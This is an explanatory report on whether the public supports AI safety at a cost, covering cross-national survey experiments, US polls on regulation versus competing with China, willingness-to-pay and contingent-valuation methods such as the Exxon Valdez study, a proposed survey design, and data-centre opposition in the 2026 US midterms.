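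### Where the preference for safety is weak

The results varied a good deal between countries. The table below shows them in percentage points, with positive numbers where respondents favoured the first of the two options.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
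| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3 | 10.5 | −4.0 |

In China and India, the preference for safety fell just short of statistical significance. The Indian estimate is uncertain, partly because the sample included few people with little education, so the weights counted some of them up to 17 times. The true gap there could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about six points. The Chinese estimate is much more precise, and a gap larger than about three points is unlikely. Without the weights, the preference is statistically significant in both countries, but in a large sample even a very small preference can be significant.

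Chinese respondents agreed more strongly than people in any other country that AI requires regulation, and they clearly wanted the government to be in charge. They were also the most optimistic about AI. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India care more about growth driven by technology, because both countries have large AI industries and are at an earlier stage of economic development. The experiment also can't rule out that some Chinese respondents hesitated to depart from official policy in a survey.

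The last column of the table, which matters most for a slowdown, shows that respondents in five of the seven countries preferred international rules to national ones. The exceptions were the United States, where respondents had no clear preference, and China, where they preferred national rules. These are the two countries whose agreement a worldwide slowdown would need most. Even for warfare, where support for international rules was strongest overall, American respondents showed no significant preference and Chinese respondents strongly favoured national rules.

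People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them badly, favoured safety more strongly. Left-right ideology made little difference, and people who answered three factual questions about AI correctly favoured safety about as much as everyone else. Three questions are a crude test of knowledge, but the results give no sign that the preference would disappear if voters learned more.

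Lundgren and Tallberg found that the safety gap was about 8.5 points smaller among people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these. They hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, but if legislators and officials resemble the first group, they may care less about AI safety than their voters do.

The experiment provides little evidence about support for delayed benefits. Facial recognition cameras and algorithms that manage workers are already in use, so a respondent who wants protection from them expects to benefit soon. The same respondent could be completely indifferent to a catastrophe in 2050.

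### When China may not slow down

Several pollsters have asked American voters about the risk of losing the country's AI lead to China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April 2026. A majority preferred stricter regulation even if America might lose its lead over China as a result. Support was lower among Republicans than Democrats, but more Republicans favored stricter regulation than opposed it. In March 2025, Change Research had found a similar majority among 2,299 voters for stricter rules, even if they would make American companies less competitive globally.

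Fox News got a similar result when it polled 1,001 registered voters between 12 and 15 December 2025. Eight in ten favoured a careful approach to developing AI in order to manage its risks, while two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. A Democratic and a Republican polling firm ran the survey together and drew a random sample from a national voter file, so an opt-in panel or an obvious partisan motive doesn't explain the majority. The word "careful" may explain part of it, since few people would say they oppose being careful.

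Most Americans also think the United States has to develop AI faster than China, according to a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September 2026, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Very few respondents wanted to stop AI completely, and more wanted to slow it down. The March 2025 Change Research survey likewise found majority support for keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress.

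Many people want both an American lead in AI and rules for it. In Gallup's survey, 79% said it was important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries. If the same people answered both questions, at least 59% of adults must have wanted both the lead and the rules. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 adults by the think tank RAND in March and April 2025. In that survey, 78% rated the importance of overseeing the most capable AI systems at 6 or more out of 10, and 72% rated American leadership that highly, so at least half of the respondents must have given both such a rating.

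A person can consistently hold both views. She might think that American companies are far enough ahead to afford some caution, or that an unsafe lead isn't worth having. Some policies also serve both aims. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 70% supported making AI companies protect their systems against foreign theft, and 64% supported export controls on AI technology. Both measures would make it harder for China to catch up, so a voter who worries mainly about China has a reason to support this kind of safety rule.

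When the two aims do conflict, people seem to want safety more. In the RAND survey, 48% gave oversight the top score of 10, compared with 37% for American leadership. In an AP-NORC poll that let people rate any number of goals as "extremely" or "very" important, about eight in ten gave one of those ratings to keeping AI under human control, but slightly under half did so for competing with China. Many of the people who tell Gallup that an American lead is important apparently think it only somewhat important.

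Agreement with other countries would weaken the argument about China, but Americans are much less united on whether to coordinate. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a second Fox News poll, of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026. Asked what AI regulation should put first, 80% chose protecting the public interest and 19% chose promoting innovation. But only 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries, while 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination and six in ten Republicans favoured acting alone.

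The AI Policy Institute asked about shared safety standards and told respondents that China might continue without restrictions while American development slowed. Respondents supported the standards by 55% to 26%, the lowest support for any safety measure in the poll. Developing AI with allies is easier to support than accepting limits alongside a rival. Gallup found that 42% favoured developing AI with a broad coalition of allies, 19% with a smaller group of close allies, and 14% alone.

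None of these results shows how many people would support slowing down only if China did the same. This attitude is a form of conditional cooperation, a willingness to contribute if enough others do. A pollster could measure it by asking a random half of the sample about a slowdown by America alone and the other half about a slowdown by both countries, with inspections. Questions about "international rules" or "working with other countries" are too vague to distinguish support for a joint slowdown from support for America slowing down alone.

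It's also unclear what people expect unilateral rules to achieve. American rules on AI in hiring or policing would protect Americans whatever China did, but rules meant to prevent a catastrophe might fail if China carried on. Voters who accept losing America's lead in exchange for stricter rules may be thinking of rules like those on hiring and policing, so the Change Research result doesn't show that they believe a lone slowdown would make the world safer.

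### What survives the counterarguments

The highest figures come from questions that make it easiest to say yes. The AI Policy Institute found that 86% of respondents agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. 84% agreed with a third statement, that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. This statement combined two claims, so respondents who doubted the first could not separately support the second.

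Some people agree with almost any survey statement, either to be polite or because agreeing takes less thought than looking for an objection. This is called agreement bias, or acquiescence. A pollster can estimate it by giving a random half of the sample the opposite statement. If 82% of one half agree that companies should wait and 30% of the other half agree that they needn't, the shares total more than 100%, so some people would have agreed with either statement. Forced choices between two policies largely avoid the problem, because there is no statement to agree with.

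In the institute's poll, support was mostly between 55% and 71% on questions that gave arguments from both supporters and critics, compared with 82% to 86% for the three one-sided statements. Opposition was mostly between 13% and 26%, compared with 6% to 8%. After reading that government testing of AI models could slow American AI development and give the government too much influence over private companies, 59% supported it and 23% opposed it. A formal safety review had 65% support and 19% opposition when the question included warnings about red tape and slower innovation. These questions concern different policies, so wording can't explain the whole difference, but this rough comparison suggests that one-sided statements may add about 20 points to support.

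When asked to choose between requiring companies to submit their models for review and letting them volunteer, 65% of respondents chose the requirement and 22% chose the voluntary approach. Support for binding rules therefore falls from more than four fifths to about two thirds when people have a real alternative. The institute wrote the arguments for both sides, and an industry lobbyist would probably have written more persuasive ones against regulation.

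A university survey makes that less worrying. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025 about five proposals before Congress to regulate AI. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation, yet majorities of both parties ultimately favoured all five proposals, so many people evidently accepted that the rules had a drawback and still wanted them.

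Which age group looks more cautious about AI depends on the question, so these questions should not all be treated as measures of the same attitude. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 73% of people aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those aged 18 to 34. By contrast, the AP-NORC center found people under 30 more worried about the pace of AI than people over 60. In Fox News polls, younger voters were more likely than older ones to favor a careful approach in December 2025, but less likely to put the public interest ahead of innovation in May 2026. Perhaps many young people dislike what AI is doing to their lives but have little faith in regulators.

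### No price, no date and no payer

Gallup's respondents accepted slower development, but Gallup didn't tell them how much slower. Someone who would tolerate the 60-day wait that Amodei suggests would give the same answer as someone who would tolerate a ten-year pause, or someone who would drop the rules as soon as they delayed a treatment she needed.

For many respondents, slower development may not be a sacrifice. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll found that 57% of Americans think AI is bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. People who hold that view, or who are among the 64% who think AI is moving too fast, give up nothing they value by choosing "more slowly". The question tests willingness to trade speed for safety only among people who want AI's benefits soon, and the published results don't show how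 they answered. Vigers and Lall come closest by reporting that people who favour speed trust AI more than people who favour the rules, which is what one would expect if the rules appeal most to those who would lose least from a slower pace.

Because the date is missing, we can't tell whether delay weakens support. Respondents could imagine the harm arriving next month or in 40 years, and the risks they take most seriously are near-term. In the same ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, but only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. A third is a large share for such an extreme outcome, but most respondents probably take "AI safety" to mean protection from something they expect fairly soon. To test the effect of delay, a researcher would have to describe the same reduction in the same risk to everyone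 and vary only the year the reduction began.

The pollsters also didn't say who would pay. The AI Policy Institute's questions describe obligations on companies, and the objections it quotes are about red tape, compliance costs and American competitiveness. Respondents could reasonably assume that OpenAI or Google would pay. They might answer differently if the question mentioned a tax or a higher phone bill, even one as small as the $300 a year that Jones's modest safety budget would cost each American. Valuation surveys include a cost to the respondent, so support can fall as that cost rises.

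The polls are even weaker evidence of how much priority voters give AI. In the May 2026 Fox News poll, 77% of voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, but they didn't have to rate any other issue as less urgent. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% expect AI to become a more important political issue, but people can expect that without planning to base their own votes on it. Exit polls are better evidence of which issues affect people's votes.

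## What people will pay once safety has a price

No published study appears to have asked the public to pay a stated sum for a lower risk of an AI catastrophe, whether through a tax, higher prices, a donation or lost income. Whether people would pay for AI safety is therefore untested.

The large sums in the economic literature come from models. Jones calculated his figure of $100,000 per person from the value of a statistical life. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that removing an immediate 10% risk of extinction would be worth giving up at least 70% of yearly consumption, but this is what an imaginary planner would choose for everyone. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment questioned real people, but none of the three features it varied cost them anything.

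Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, has come closer than most pollsters to testing whether people still support AI safety when it involves trade-offs. According to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026), 2,036 people answered Fathom's online survey between 29 January and 4 February. They first rated 20 principles for a good future with AI, then saw the same principles with a trade-off attached. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that support barely changed. Some 86% still thought it important to verify AI systems "even if it slows innovation", and 87% wanted accountability even if it exposed companies to lawsuits.

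Those costs fall mainly on companies. Axios says that other trade-offs mentioned higher costs for taxpayers, but Fathom gave no sum for a household, so a respondent could imagine paying $5 or $5,000. Support weakened when the trade-off was a loss of national control. While 83% favoured slowing the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) until its risks are better understood, only 47% supported international cooperation, and 34% did so if America had to cede control. Although 90% rated child safety "very important", Fathom found people split between requiring verification before a product's launch and allowing a faster launch with monitoring afterwards.

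In *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, Alex Chan and Melisa Kurtis (2026) registered a planned experiment with about 1,500 American adults that includes a donation task with real payments. The experiment is about whether people accept AI in roles such as judging court cases or controlling weapons, so it may show how much they will pay to act on a moral objection to AI, but it won't measure what they would pay for a lower risk of catastrophe.

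### Bidding for protection from a data leak

Researchers have more evidence on what people will pay to protect themselves. Some of it comes from auctions, where, unlike in surveys, people bid real money. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), an experiment in which people could bid up to $15 of bonus money for access to their preferred AI model, notes that surveys measure attitudes well but predict behaviour poorly, because respondents pay nothing for their answers.

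The experiment used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) procedure. Each person states the most she would pay, and a computer draws a price at random. If her bid is at least as high as the price, she buys at that price. Otherwise she buys nothing.

Her bid determines whether she buys but not what she pays, so she does best to bid what the item is worth to her. Suppose a subscription is worth $8 to her. If she bids $5 and the price is $6, she misses a purchase that would have left her $2 better off. If she bids $12 and the price is $11, she pays $3 more than the subscription is worth to her. *PRISM-X* (2026) used a similar procedure to price weekly subscriptions to AI assistants. People don't always see at once why bidding this way is best, so the study explained the reasoning to participants and tested whether they had understood it.

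In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used BDM to measure how much people would pay for protection against a data leak. The 610 participants earned coins, worth two cents each, by shopping on a simulated website. A standard basket earned 20 coins. A basket personalised by an AI system earned 35 but required them to share personal data, which might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm. A leak raised the price of their next purchase by 30 coins. Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, while others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. In a comparison group, people who chose the AI faced the same odds of the same surcharge, but from a lottery instead of a leak.

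Participants then bid for a label that guaranteed no leak in a second round of shopping, while the comparison group bid to avoid the lottery. Bids could range from 0 to 30 coins, and the computer drew the price from the same range.

The label is worth at most 15 coins, because the personalised basket is worth only 15 coins more than the standard one. Someone who would avoid the AI without the label should bid the full 15, since the label lets her use it safely. Someone who would use the AI anyway should bid less, because to her the label is worth only the expected loss from a leak plus whatever she would pay to avoid the unpleasantness of having her data exposed. At a known risk of 30%, the expected loss is 0.3 × 30, or 9 coins.

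But people who had avoided the AI actually bid less than those who had used it, an average of 13.6 coins (27 cents) compared with 17.7 (35 cents). The users' average bid was more than the label could be worth to them. Erlei and colleagues conclude that people are willing to pay for data security when they can trust the guarantee, and that AI users even overpay for it.

The bids are weaker evidence of demand for privacy than that conclusion suggests. They were about the same in the comparison group, where no data could leak, so participants were probably paying mainly to avoid an uncertain surcharge. Fifteen coins was also the midpoint of the scale, so careless bids would average out near it. Overbidding also cost little, since someone who valued the label at 9 coins but bid 17.7 would lose only about 1.3 coins on average, or less than three cents. The best sign that privacy itself mattered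 is how participants revised their bids after learning their first-round results. Those whose data had leaked raised their bids by about three coins, while those who had lost the lottery hardly changed theirs.

The possibility of a leak discouraged people from using the AI only when the odds were vague. When participants knew that the risk was 30%, about half chose personalisation whether or not a leak was possible. When they knew only the range, 56% of the lottery group chose it, compared with 42% where a leak could expose people's preferences and 34% where it could expose their age, gender and income. There are no agreed odds for an AI catastrophe either, and this result suggests that uncertainty about a danger can make people more careful. But the label was certain to work, whereas a voter asked to pay for AI safety may doubt the remedy as well as the danger.

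Leaks in the experiment also cost people money within minutes. Erlei and colleagues point out that real leaks usually do their harm later, so people may discount that harm, which could be one reason earlier studies found much less willingness to pay for privacy.

Most importantly for AI safety, the label protected only its buyer, so people had nothing to gain by leaving the purchase to somebody else. The same is true in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), which asked people to choose between hypothetical AI subscriptions with different monthly prices and data protections. Even strong demand for such private safety wouldn't show that people would pay for a public good.

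König, Wurster and Siewert (2022) ran a conjoint experiment and reported the result in their title, *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI*. An AI system that explains its decisions helps the person who buys it, while the environmental benefit of a greener system goes almost entirely to other people. Free-riding could explain this result, but so could a lack of interest in AI's environmental impact. Because each consumer was choosing only for herself, the experiment can't show whether the same people would vote for a rule requiring everyone to buy green AI.

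### The Exxon Valdez vote

A lower risk of catastrophe has no market price, so economists who want to value something like it have to describe it to people and ask what they would pay. This method is called contingent valuation because the answers depend on the situation described. Its most famous use came after the oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska's Prince William Sound in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil.

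After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, the State of Alaska wanted to know how much the damage to Prince William Sound mattered to Americans who would never visit it. Richard Carson and colleagues (1992) tried to measure this in *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values Resulting from the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill*. "Passive use" value is the value people place on a wilderness without fishing in it, visiting it or using it in any other way.

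In early 1991, interviewers visited 1,043 people at home and used maps and photographs to describe the spill. They explained that without new precautions, another spill would probably do similar damage within ten years. Under the proposed programme, two Coast Guard ships would escort each loaded tanker through the Sound to help prevent accidents and contain any spilled oil. The programme would end after ten years, when all the tankers would have double hulls.

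Oil companies would pay part of the cost through a special tax, and each household would pay a one-time charge added to its federal income tax. The interviewers also gave reasons to vote against the programme, such as wanting to spend the money on other problems. They then asked whether the respondent would vote for it at a particular price, which varied at random between households. Support was 67% at $10, 52% at $30, 51% at $60 and 34% at $120.

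A follow-up question offered a higher price to people who had said yes and a lower one to those who had said no. From both answers, Carson and colleagues estimated that the median household would pay about $31, or roughly $75 in today's money. Across about 91 million households, this came to $2.8 billion. They used the median to be cautious, because the mean was much higher and depended heavily on assumptions about the few people willing to pay a great deal.

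The payment method matters as much as the price. Every household would have to pay the tax, so respondents had no reason to free-ride, as they might have if the interviewers had asked for donations. A yes-or-no question also resembles a real ballot. Most people can decide whether escort ships are worth $30, even though they don't know the most they would pay for them.

The Exxon Valdez study is a fairly close precedent for AI safety, because respondents had to decide whether to pay now to prevent a disaster within the next ten years, mostly for the benefit of places they would never see. The danger was much easier to believe in, though, because a spill had just happened, and the remedy of ships escorting tankers was easy to picture. People who doubted that the escorts would work were still less likely to vote for them. Respondents in an AI study would have far more doubts of this kind.

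### The NOAA panel's rules

The study alarmed companies that might have to pay for future spills, and Exxon funded research criticising the method. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to write rules for assessing damage from oil spills, so it asked an expert panel led by two Nobel laureates in economics, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, whether courts could rely on such surveys.

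The 1993 *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* concluded that a good survey could produce estimates reliable enough for a court to use as a starting point, but the panel set a demanding standard. It wanted interviewers to question a random sample of people, preferably face to face, and ask how they would vote on a tax. Before the vote, respondents should hear an accurate description of the programme and be reminded that paying would leave them less money for other things, and that there were similar goods the programme wouldn't affect. They should also be able to decline to vote. Afterwards, the interviewer should ask why they voted as they did and check whether they had understood and believed the scenario.

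When it was unclear which method to use, the panel preferred the one that gave the lower value. It also recommended averaging answers from surveys taken at different times. This would be especially useful for AI, since a survey taken the week after a major hacking incident might give quite different answers from one taken six months earlier. Finally, a survey should show that people would pay more for a larger benefit.

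*Willingness to pay for basic research* (2016) surveyed people about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. It asked whether they would make a single payment of €30 and reminded them that this would leave them less to spend on other things. They could also give an answer between yes and no, because someone may want to support fundamental research without knowing precisely what the money will buy. The same is true of AI safety research, so a survey that allowed only yes or no would count some people who are unsure as supporters or opponents.

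### Promises, payments and 200,000 birds

Critics of contingent valuation argue that people promise more than they would pay. This tendency, known as hypothetical bias, also casts doubt on survey pledges to give up income for the climate. A respondent may want to please the interviewer, or may like the programme and forget her other expenses. When the question is about donations, she also has a selfish reason to exaggerate, because if her promise helps persuade somebody to start the programme, she can enjoy the benefit without giving anything.

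*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy et al., 2005) compared hypothetical with actual payments across 28 studies. In the median comparison, people said they would pay 1.35 times what they actually paid. The average was well above that because some comparisons showed a far larger gap. Dividing a survey's answers by 1.35 would seldom change a policy decision, so defenders of these surveys find the median reassuring. But a researcher who studies a new subject such as AI can't know in advance whether her survey will be typical or extreme.

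Defenders also reply that the bias should be smaller when the answer might have consequences. In *Incentive and Informational Properties of Preference Questions* (2007), Richard Carson and Theodore Groves argue that people have good reason to answer a single yes-or-no question truthfully if they think officials will take notice of the survey and that they will have to pay the tax if it passes. Christian Vossler and Joe Kerkvliet (2003) found some support for this in Corvallis, Oregon, where survey answers about paying for riverfront improvements closely matched the votes in a referendum. But Ronald Cummings and colleagues (1997) had groups vote on whether every member would contribute to a public good, and found that more people voted yes when no money would change hands. A voting format helps, but it doesn't guarantee honest answers when people know the vote isn't real.

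The other main objection is that answers barely change even when the amount of good provided varies enormously. William Desvousges and colleagues (1993), in research funded by Exxon, asked people what they would pay to prevent migratory birds from dying in waste-oil ponds. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

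Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch had proposed an explanation in *Valuing Public Goods* (1992). They argued that people who offer money for a good cause are buying moral satisfaction, and that a small cause can provide about as much of it as a large one. If this is right, the $80 measures how much people like to help birds, and multiplying it by the number of households does not show what the birds are worth.

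Michael Hanemann, an economist who had worked on the Exxon Valdez study, replied in *Valuing the Environment through Contingent Valuation* (1994) that the bird study was badly designed. Respondents also read what share of the bird population would die in each of the three cases: "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%". Someone who paid attention to these percentages could reasonably treat the cases as nearly the same. The researchers had also recruited people in shopping malls and asked them to name a sum rather than vote on a price. Carson later listed some thirty studies in which people offered significantly more for a larger benefit.

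These replies are convincing about the birds, but less so about the risk of death. The second 100,000 birds may well matter less to someone than the first. But a person who would pay $100 to lower her risk of dying by 1 in 10,000 ought to pay nearly $200 to lower it by 2 in 10,000, as long as both sums are small compared with her income. It isn't enough for survey answers to be "significantly" higher for the larger reduction. *Willingness to Pay for Health Protection* (Hammitt and Graham, 1999) reviewed surveys on health risks and found that answers usually rose much less than they should.

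Willingness to pay is even harder to measure when the probabilities are very small. *Risk Aversion and Catastrophic Risks* (2016) discusses a 1998 experiment that asked people whether they would swallow one of a billion identical pills for $220,000, knowing that one pill was deadly. About half refused. If a life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-billion risk of death is worth one cent, but someone who refuses $220,000 implicitly values her life at more than $220 trillion. She may not want to gamble with her life, or may not believe the odds are so low. Either way, economists can't sensibly scale up her answer to estimate what she would pay to avoid a 1% risk.

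Phaedra Corso and colleagues (2001) asked people how much they would pay for safer cars and showed some of them the risk as a few marked dots among thousands. The amounts rose roughly in proportion to the reduction in risk among people who saw the dots, but not among people who saw no visual aid. People are therefore insensitive to scale at least partly because they don't grasp the numbers, and a careful AI study could reduce this problem by explaining them better.

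### A survey that would test support for AI safety

A valid study could adapt the Exxon Valdez vote. Respondents would read about a federal programme to test powerful AI models and block the release of dangerous ones. They would also read that, during a particular ten-year period, there is a 10-in-1,000 chance that AI causes a disaster that kills nearly everyone in the country. The programme would lower that chance. Each respondent would then vote for or against a single version of it, with four features varying at random:

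| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Extra household tax, each year for five years | $25, $100, $400 or $1,200 |
| Chance of disaster with the programme | 9 in 1,000 or 5 in 1,000 |
| Start of the ten years of protection | Next year, in 10 years or in 30 years |
| Countries taking part | America alone; America and its allies; these countries and China, with inspections |

The taxes would range from a small sum to more than Jones's modest safety budget, which would cost a household of two or three people about $750 a year. Respondents would see the chance of disaster as coloured squares on a grid of 1,000. The interviewer would mention other uses for the money, give the best arguments against the programme, and, if it is true, say that Congress will receive the results.

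The date needs careful wording. If the danger were 30 years away, a sensible voter might reject the tax because they thought there was plenty of time to act later. Every version would therefore have to say that the work takes decades and succeeds only if it starts now. Otherwise, the researcher would mistake wanting to wait for not caring about the future. Respondents' ages also matter, because an 80-year-old who votes against protection that starts in 30 years may expect to be dead by then.

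The effect of other countries' participation could also be misinterpreted, because people might prefer a joint programme either because they think it fair that others pay or because they think a lone American effort would fail. Researchers would tell respondents that the reduction in risk was the same whoever took part, then ask what reduction they actually expected. If China's participation raised support even among people who expected the same reduction either way, this would be evidence of conditional cooperation.

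The same question would help to separate the effect of delay from the effect of doubt. Suppose the median household would pay $200 a year for protection that starts at once but only $100 if it starts in 30 years. If people thought both programmes were equally likely to work, this would imply a discount rate of about 2.3% a year, lower than either of the US government's two official rates. If they thought the later programme was half as likely to work, doubt alone could explain the difference. Some people may adjust their stated beliefs to justify their vote, so a random half of the sample should answer the question about beliefs before voting.

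With 8,000 respondents, about 4,000 would see each size of risk reduction, enough to measure the difference in support between the two sizes to within about 2.2 percentage points. About 2,700 would see each starting date, so the difference between any two dates could be measured to within about 2.7 points. If the 5-in-1,000 reduction in risk won barely more votes than the 1-in-1,000 reduction, the researcher could report that people want AI safety but shouldn't claim to know how much it is worth to them.

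To estimate hypothetical bias, a further 2,000 people could vote in groups of 50. In half the groups, each member would receive $20, and the group would decide by majority vote whether everyone must give $10 of it to a named AI safety organisation. The other groups would vote on the same proposal hypothetically, with no money paid or collected. These votes couldn't replace the main survey, because $10 a head is far too little to measurably reduce the risk of catastrophe. The gap between the real and hypothetical votes would suggest how far to mark down the survey's results.

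## The 2026 US midterm elections: data centres, AI rules and what decided votes

On 3 November 2026, American voters gave Democrats control of both the House and the Senate. Many of the winners had campaigned against AI data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Two donor networks had also spent well over $100 million on candidates who shared their views on AI rules. The election is therefore a chance to see whether the concern about AI people express in polls affects how they vote.

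### AI among the other issues

In the national exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote and another 33% called them a major factor. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) gives the total as 56%, citing NBC News. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also puts it at over half, but adds that data centres weren't the most crucial issue. These two reports aren't independent evidence, because the television networks and the Associated Press shared a single poll by the research company SSRS. Nearly nine in ten voters in that poll called the cost of living a crucial or major factor, according to The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*.

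Those totals probably understate the gap, because voters could call any number of issues "major". Fewer than a quarter of voters called AI and data centres "crucial", which is a stricter test. Majorities of young voters, Latinos and women called the cost of living crucial, according to CBS News (2026).

If AI had led one in twenty of the 23% to switch from a Republican to a Democrat, about 1.2% of all votes would have changed sides and the margin would have moved by 2.3 points. That could decide a close election. But the exit poll can't show how many people switched, because a lifelong Democrat who dislikes data centres can honestly call them crucial to a vote she would have cast anyway.

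The question also combined AI with data centres, so the 56% includes people who were angry about a data centre near their home but had no opinion on testing AI models. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published in October, asked about AI alone. Among registered voters, 44% said AI was very important to their vote, which put it 11th of 16 issues, far behind the economy at 84%. The figure was 54% among supporters of Democratic candidates and 34% among supporters of Republicans. Data centres may account for some of the 12-point difference between the two polls, but Pew also used a different scale and included people who didn't end up voting.

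Shortly before the election, about four in ten registered voters told AP-NORC that new laws regulating AI should be a high priority for the next Congress, according to National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*. Twice as many said so about lowering living costs, and about seven in ten about ending the war with Iran. Yet a larger share supported a drastic AI policy than called AI laws a high priority. In a CNBC survey described in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, 52% of registered voters thought companies should pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes rules.

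AI ranked low as an issue but was quickly gaining importance. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, a presentation based on surveys up to March 2026, ranked it 29th of 39 issues but found that it had gained more importance over the year than any other. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* emphasised that AI had already overtaken guns, climate change and abortion, though those issues ranked low too. In Pew's October list, AI was a point or two behind guns and abortion and slightly ahead of the environment. AI was roughly 70% of the way down both the Blue Rose and Pew lists, but they contained different issues, so comparing them can't show how far AI rose between the two surveys.

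### Why data centres brought people to the polls

PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reports local complaints that data centres are noisy, lower the value of nearby homes and use a lot of energy and water. Someone who lives beside a proposed site knows roughly when these problems will begin, which company will cause them and which local officials could refuse permission. This gives an ordinary household the kind of concentrated stake that Olson thought helps companies to organise. Safety rules, by contrast, would lower a risk to the whole country by an amount that nobody can see, perhaps years later.

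Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) found that opposition to data centres rose from 42% in December 2025 to 63% in July 2026, while support fell from 33% to 27%. Most of the net increase in opposition therefore came from people who had been neutral or unsure. Pew also found that 43% of registered voters would dislike a political leader "a lot" for supporting data centres in their area, while only 3% would like them a lot for it.

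On election day, voters in 13 states decided ballot questions on data centres and approved restrictions in 40 of 41 cases. Truthout reports that 77% of voters in Edgewater, Florida, and 82% in Alhambra, California, supported a ban. In Ohio, 11 municipalities banned data centres and another seven tightened their rules. More than 500 local jurisdictions had approved bans or moratoriums before the election.

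These ballot measures are the clearest evidence that feelings about AI's physical expansion affect votes, because they let people vote on one issue separately from a candidate's party and other positions. Some voters were also willing to give up tax revenue. In earlier CBS polling, more people thought a data centre would be good for local tax revenue than bad for it. But campaigners tend to seek a vote where they expect to win, so the 40 victories don't mean that almost every American town would have voted the same way.

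The measures are much weaker evidence about support for delayed benefits. A ban in Alhambra protects residents from the noise immediately, and they stay protected even if the company builds the same data centre 50 miles away. The ban makes AI safer only if enough places pass bans to slow the whole industry. Residents who vote for a ban are protecting themselves, much like the shoppers who bid for a guarantee against a data leak.

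Few people who oppose data centres say it is because AI is dangerous. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, in which 65% opposed data centres in their communities. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% a broad distrust of AI and the industry, and 10% utility costs. At least one person in the distrustful group was concerned about safety, and wanted AI "proven safe" before any massive deployment.

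A New York Times/Siena poll of 1,503 likely voters in September found a similar pattern, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026). The most common concern was water and the environment (32%), followed by effects on communities and resources (21%). Another 18% cited a general distrust or dislike of AI, and 10% concerns about regulation. Even if everyone in the last two groups was thinking of a catastrophe, which is very unlikely, they would make up little more than a quarter.

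Local nuisance explains only part of the opposition, though. When Times/Siena asked about building data centres anywhere in the United States, 61% were opposed. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll reported by The Pulse of NH, about two thirds opposed new data centres in the country, and only somewhat more opposed them in their own communities. Most opponents therefore object even to data centres they will never see or hear. The AI Policy Institute found that attaching AI guardrails to a local data centre reduced opposition by a third, which also suggests that some of the anger is about AI itself.

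### Electricity bills, jobs, distrust and Trump

Some of the anger was about electricity bills. Associated Press' *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) describes how Georgia Democrats ousted two Republicans from the state's utility commission in November 2025, after Georgia Power's monthly bills rose six times in two years. Analysts blamed rising American bills on data centres, among other things, including the cost of modernising the grid and protecting it from extreme weather. On this reading, much of the concern about AI is really about the cost of living. Only 10% of The Conversation's respondents mentioned utility costs, but people answering an open question often give just the first reason that comes to mind, so bills may matter more than that.

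Jobs are another possible explanation. In a March survey by Blue Rose Research, 79% of respondents were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI. While 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year, only 52% were concerned about losing a job for any reason. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, since it includes jobs lost to AI. Mentioning AI apparently makes some people more worried, so the 56% is probably inflated. Jobs and local economies accounted for only 9% of the concerns in the Times/Siena poll.

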